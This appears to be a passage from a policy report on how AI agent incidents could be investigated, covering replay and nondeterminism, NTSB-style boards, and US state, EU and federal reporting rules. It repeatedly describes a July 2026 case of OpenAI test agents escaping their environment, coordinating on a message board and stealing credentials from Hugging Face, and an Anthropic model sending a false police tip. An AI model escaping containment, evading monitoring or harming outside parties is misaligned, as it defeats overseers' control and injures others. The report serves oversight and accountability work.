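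In practice, a language model can produce different outputs from the same input even at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces these differences to limited numerical precision. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101.

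Servers process requests from many users together in batches. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a different batch size can lead the software to add the same numbers in a different order. An agent's output can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

Most rounding differences are harmless, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change can then determine whether the model writes "approve" or "reject", and everything after that word may differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found hardly any variation in probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant variation in those between 0.2 and 0.8. The combined effect can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

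Longer runs are harder to replay exactly. If each step has a 99% chance of coming out the same, a run of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of repeating exactly. Web pages and databases may also have changed since the incident, and some actions, such as sending a payment, should not be repeated for a replay.

To come close to a replay, an investigator would need:

- the exact model version, which somebody has to keep available;
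- the full input at each step, including instructions, memory and retrieved documents;
- the model's actual outputs and the result of every tool call;
- the temperature, other sampling settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws;
- the hardware and software versions, and either the batch conditions or a mode that makes the output independent of them.

The stored tool results can replace live ones, so the agent receives the old web page instead of the new one. This works only until the agent makes a call it did not make the first time, because that call has no stored result.

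Engineers can make a model repeat its part of a run exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls this a "tractable engineering problem", though the available methods slow the system down. One method enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so a company could turn it on only for agents that move money.

An exact replay mainly confirms that the record is accurate. To find the cause, an investigator has to change one thing and run both versions many times. Suppose an agent paid a fraudulent account after reading a forged document. If the agent makes the payment in 30 of 50 runs with the document and 2 of 50 without it, the document almost certainly contributed. A single rerun with the document would have a 40% chance of not producing the payment, which could lead the investigator to wrongly rule out the document.

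The definition of a decisive error in Who&When has the same problem. A run that succeeds after someone corrects a step might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction. Before blaming the step, an investigator should also rerun the task without the correction and count how often it fails.

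## Who may investigate AI incidents and what they may see

Usually only the developer has the model, inputs and settings that an investigator needs to rerun a failed agent. Transport investigators have legal powers to demand such material. Current law mostly requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report incidents and leaves the investigation to them.

### The NTSB and its party system

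The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and documents, enter the site of an accident and inspect related records. If a company ignores a subpoena, the board can ask a federal court to enforce it. After an aircraft accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all related records until the board takes custody of them or releases them.

The board gets much of its evidence by inviting companies and public bodies whose staff, products or operations were involved to become parties to the inquiry. Each party sends technical experts, who join the investigators' working groups and help to interpret the data. Parties can propose findings, but the board itself determines the probable cause. They may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives, or publish investigative information without permission.

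Letting a manufacturer take part in an investigation gives investigators access to the engineers who know what a log entry means. No public body could employ an expert on every aircraft and car. The main objection is that the company helps to investigate its own product and sees the evidence early, while injured people and their lawyers cannot take part.

The subpoena power makes this easier to defend, because the board does not depend on a party's goodwill. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published its own account of the crash. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. Either way, Tesla still had to answer the board's requests for data. METR, which worked on terms it had agreed with OpenAI, had no subpoena power.

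The board publishes its final reports and a docket of factual evidence. Claimants can't use the board's report in a suit for damages, though they can use factual records it is based on.

However, the board can only recommend changes. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, it made 50 safety recommendations, according to its statement on the ALERT Act, a House bill to carry them out (NTSB, 2026). In an earlier letter, the board objected that the bill would leave many of them unimplemented (NTSB, 2026). If an AI investigation board had the same powers, a developer could repeat a failure even after the board had explained it well.

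The NTSB is separate from the regulators whose decisions it examines, but its members have less job security than they did. According to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. The board also covers only transport, so it can investigate a robotaxi that passes a school bus but not an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers.

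### Great Britain's inspectors

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a similar role for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. The Secretary of State for Transport appoints inspectors, who investigate incidents to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They may enter premises and require people to provide information, and the Act provides for reports on their findings.

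The inspectors' work is separate from compliance checks and penalties, which belong to the Act's regulatory scheme for the companies behind the vehicles. Under that scheme, a company can commit an offence by withholding safety information or giving false information, and its senior managers can be personally liable. A company that acted as Cruise did, leaving the dragging of the pedestrian out of its first reports, would risk prosecution as well as a fine.

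On paper, the inspectors are less independent than the NTSB, because the minister who appoints them is also responsible for authorising the vehicles. This may matter less in practice, since Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigation branches also belong to the transport department but have a good reputation for independence.

The inspectors have not yet investigated any incidents. The government aims to have the full regime operating from the second half of 2027, and was still collecting views on much of the framework through a call for evidence that opened in December 2025. Ministers planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. If one of those vehicles crashed before the inspectors started work, the police and the body that issued the permit would probably investigate.

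### Reporting, auditing and investigating

Reporting, auditing and investigating serve different purposes, though debates about AI incidents often treat them as interchangeable. A report alerts an authority to an incident. An audit checks whether a company's controls exist and work as the company claims, and it can take place when nothing has gone wrong. An investigation reconstructs one event and looks for its causes.

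A regulator would have learned from a report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had left their test environment. An auditor might have found that OpenAI's monitors did not run on those tests. Only an investigator would have asked why the staff who found the agents' message board on 27 June let the tests continue, which METR's agreed questions did not cover.

### What the state laws require

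California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
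- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under California's SB 53, the developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must identify the incident and explain why it qualifies. Developers must keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but the law has no general duty to preserve an incident's logs or hand them to the state.

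The definition also misses serious events. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This seems a fair reading of the law. The agents stole credentials and data, but nobody was killed or physically injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property losses. The fourth category might have applied if the agents' deception had materially increased the risk of such a catastrophe, but that is hard to show.

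New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its amended version adopts California's definition. The same attack would therefore probably fall below New York's threshold too. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law. A shorter deadline helps an authority request evidence before the company deletes it, but only if the incident is reportable.

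Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on audits by requiring large developers to have an independent one every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that this is a first for a state law. An annual audit could reveal that a developer deletes its logs too soon or leaves some tests unmonitored. But it is a poor substitute for an investigation, because the evidence may be gone if the auditor arrives ten months after an incident.

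### What the EU requires

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, well before the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

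Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice commit to sending a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the root cause and relevant data on near misses. Signatories also keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years.

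This is the strongest preservation rule among the current regimes for advanced models, but it covers only what the developer gathered. A transcript that nobody copied before its routine deletion date is lost despite the five-year rule.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from these providers, conduct its own model evaluations and appoint independent experts to help. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine them. It could use these powers to reconstruct an incident, but they are meant for checking compliance and systemic risks. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

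The duties also may not fully cover incidents inside a laboratory. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI might have had a good argument that it did not have to report that model's behaviour, even though the victim was a separate company.

### The White House accord and the federal guidance

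The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

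The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's task force and the six companies set a timetable for this at a meeting in December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor hired by the company and reporting to its board can still find real faults, but the public may never see the findings, and the auditor cannot demand a file the company withholds.

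According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. The day after it asked Michael, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

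The agencies' definition is much wider than California's. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Under these definitions, OpenAI probably had something to report in late May, when its staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, about six weeks before the attack.

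The definition's test for uninstructed actions could be hard to apply. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed it, which excludes actions an agent takes because of hidden instructions in a web page. In July, however, many agents took assignments from other agents, and it is unclear whether a misbehaving agent that directs another counts as an adversarial source. A developer also may not know who directed an action until it has read the transcripts, so the safest approach is to report the incident before classifying it.

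According to Hoefer, the practices include preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs, analysing root causes and strengthening controls before restarting the system. An investigator would want a law to require much the same things, but companies are free to ignore these practices.

### Comparing the bodies

The table compares the bodies by what they could do after a serious incident.

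| Body | Power to demand records | Independence | Expertise | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Subpoena, in transport only | Separate from regulators; members easier to remove since 2026 | Experienced with vehicle logs; borrows company engineers | Final report and factual docket |
| British inspectors | Statutory powers, once the regime operates | Minister appoints them | Still to build | Reports under the Act |
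| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports; no investigative role under SB 53 | State agency | Emergency management | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and evaluate models | Part of the Commission | AI specialists; may appoint outside experts | No general duty to publish incident findings |
| Auditors under the accord | Whatever the company grants | The company chooses them | Depends on the firm | None; reports go to the company's board |

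The NTSB has the best combination of powers, but its remit is transport accidents. The AI Office has the right remit and considerable powers, but it is also a regulator. If it approved a developer's safety measures and they failed, it would have to examine its own judgement. The NTSB avoids this problem because it does not regulate.

### Gaps that better deadlines would not close

Reporting rules depend on somebody recognising an incident. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company can meet it even if it went months without checking for incidents. A duty to review logs within a set time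 would address this better than a shorter reporting deadline.

Automated monitoring will not catch every incident either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Signs of an incident may also be spread across the developer, a cloud provider and the companies that build on the model, so no one can see them all. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely use them as warnings.

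Authorities also disagree about what a report is for. The European Commission's draft template covers the product's version and the likely cause, and leaves root causes to a final report. The OECD's framework includes much more about causes from the outset. A short form is better for alerting an authority, because a company can fill it in during an emergency, but it omits too much for comparing incidents. Requiring a short report first and a fuller one later would serve both purposes, as long as someone enforces the second requirement.

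Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The July attack could be one incident, two if the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems is counted separately, or about 700 if each agent is counted. Until authorities agree on a counting rule, the number of reports a company files is a poor measure of its safety.

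### Proposals in the US Congress

U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* on 25 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The bill would give companies seven days after discovering certain dangerous incidents to notify the Department of Commerce, which would have to inform Congress of the most serious ones within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. Reportable incidents would include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, so the bill would cover some events before they cause harm.

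Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control of a model would count even if it harmed nobody, so the requirement would probably have covered the July attack. Larger developers would also need annual independent audits, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

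The commentary's main objection is that the bill would require incident reports without giving the department the power to investigate them. The department could not subpoena anyone or demand documents under the bill. A report would need to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally, unless later regulations required more.

The bill would also displace the parts of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 that deal with transparency, audits and incident reporting. A single national rule would spare developers from filing several versions of the same report. But the bill has no clause linking this displacement to the federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the state laws could remain displaced with nothing to replace them. The commentary also objects that the bill dropped an earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers.

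#### A dedicated review board

In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The United States previously had a similar board for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 under an executive order. In 2024 it published a well-regarded inquiry into an intrusion at Microsoft, but it had no subpoena power. The government dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of telecoms companies (*Congress moves at tech pace*). A board meant to outlast one administration therefore needs its own statute, and preferably its own budget.

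Few people understand the most advanced models well, and most of them work for the companies a board would investigate. The NTSB's party system is a partial solution, since it would let a small permanent staff borrow the developer's engineers but keep control of the conclusions. The board would also need experts from rival laboratories or universities to check the engineers' work, and rules to stop rivals from learning the developer's secrets.

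In July the US administration was weighing an independent regulator to vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The regulator would resemble FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Vetting happens mainly before release, so the regulator would investigate incidents only if its founders also gave it that task.

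None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Moran may well try again. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he co-chairs a House caucus on AI safety, which has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, and plans bills on responding to AI incidents. The most obvious obstacle is the White House, which Smalley describes as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI.

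### Conflicts over access

An investigator with a subpoena would still face four objections to seeing the full record. Each has some merit but can be addressed in a way that hinders the investigation less than refusing access would.

#### Personal data

An agent's transcript can contain a user's medical history, passwords or private messages. Removing names does not fully protect this information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

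Restricting who sees the data, and for how long, is safer than relying on pseudonyms alone. A developer could delete routine logs on schedule and keep only those connected with an incident. The retention period should match how long people have to act on the harm. In 2022 the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended keeping certain data from self-driving vehicles for 39 months, which covers the three years people usually have to sue for an injury, plus a short margin.

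US courts have already had to balance these interests. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase. The order, which ended that autumn, covered a huge number of people with no connection to the dispute. The court later required OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed and limits on their use. Preserving only the relevant logs would have avoided keeping most of the unrelated users' data, but that works only if someone can identify those logs early.

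#### Trade secrets

Transcripts can reveal a great deal to rivals about how a company trains its models. Secure review on the company's premises lets investigators read the originals without taking copies away. METR's visits to OpenAI are good evidence that this can work, at least when the company agrees.

On-site review does not settle who decides what the public may read. OpenAI controlled the redactions in METR's report. Under the NTSB's statute, the board decides what to publish, within limits that protect trade secrets. That is the better rule for AI. The company should be able to argue for a redaction, but the investigator should make the decision and describe in general terms what the report omits.

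#### Legal privilege

In the United States, a client's confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice are privileged, and documents prepared for expected litigation have some protection. Companies often hire forensic experts through their lawyers for this reason, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike. The practice allows frank advice about legal risk, but it can keep the best technical account of an incident from investigators.

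Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that after a data breach, lawyers often discourage forensic firms from writing down their findings and recommendations, in case a court orders the company to disclose them. The explanation may then never be recorded in a form that anyone can learn from.

Privilege, however, protects communications and not the facts behind them. A company can't make a server log secret by sending it to a lawyer. It can instead have engineers preserve the logs and write a factual timeline for the investigator, while lawyers advise separately on liability. One reason to separate the work is a 2020 ruling in which a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

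#### Fear of punishment

A candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer notes that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects to be penalised for candour will report late and write as little as it can.

GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect those who report early and candidly from some penalties. Aviation has the longest experience with them. Since 1976 US pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident.

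The system has received more than a million reports, which is good evidence that protection encourages reporting. The evidence that protection prevents accidents is weaker, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The comparison with AI companies is also imperfect, because pilots fear losing their licences, while developers may fear lawsuits and bad publicity much more than fines.

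A 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure is a closer model. The reports it requires cannot be used as evidence in court, and filing one does not waive legal privilege. Claimants can still obtain the underlying logs through the usual legal routes. An AI law could likewise protect the reports but not the logs, so that a company could report an incident without creating evidence against itself and an injured person could still prove what the system did.

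The safe harbour should apply only if the report is complete. If it covered omissions like Cruise's, it would reward companies for withholding information, which it is meant to discourage. Employees also need protection, because they may be the only people who know that a report is incomplete. SB 53 protects some of them, and the FRONTIER Act would be a natural place to extend that protection nationwide.
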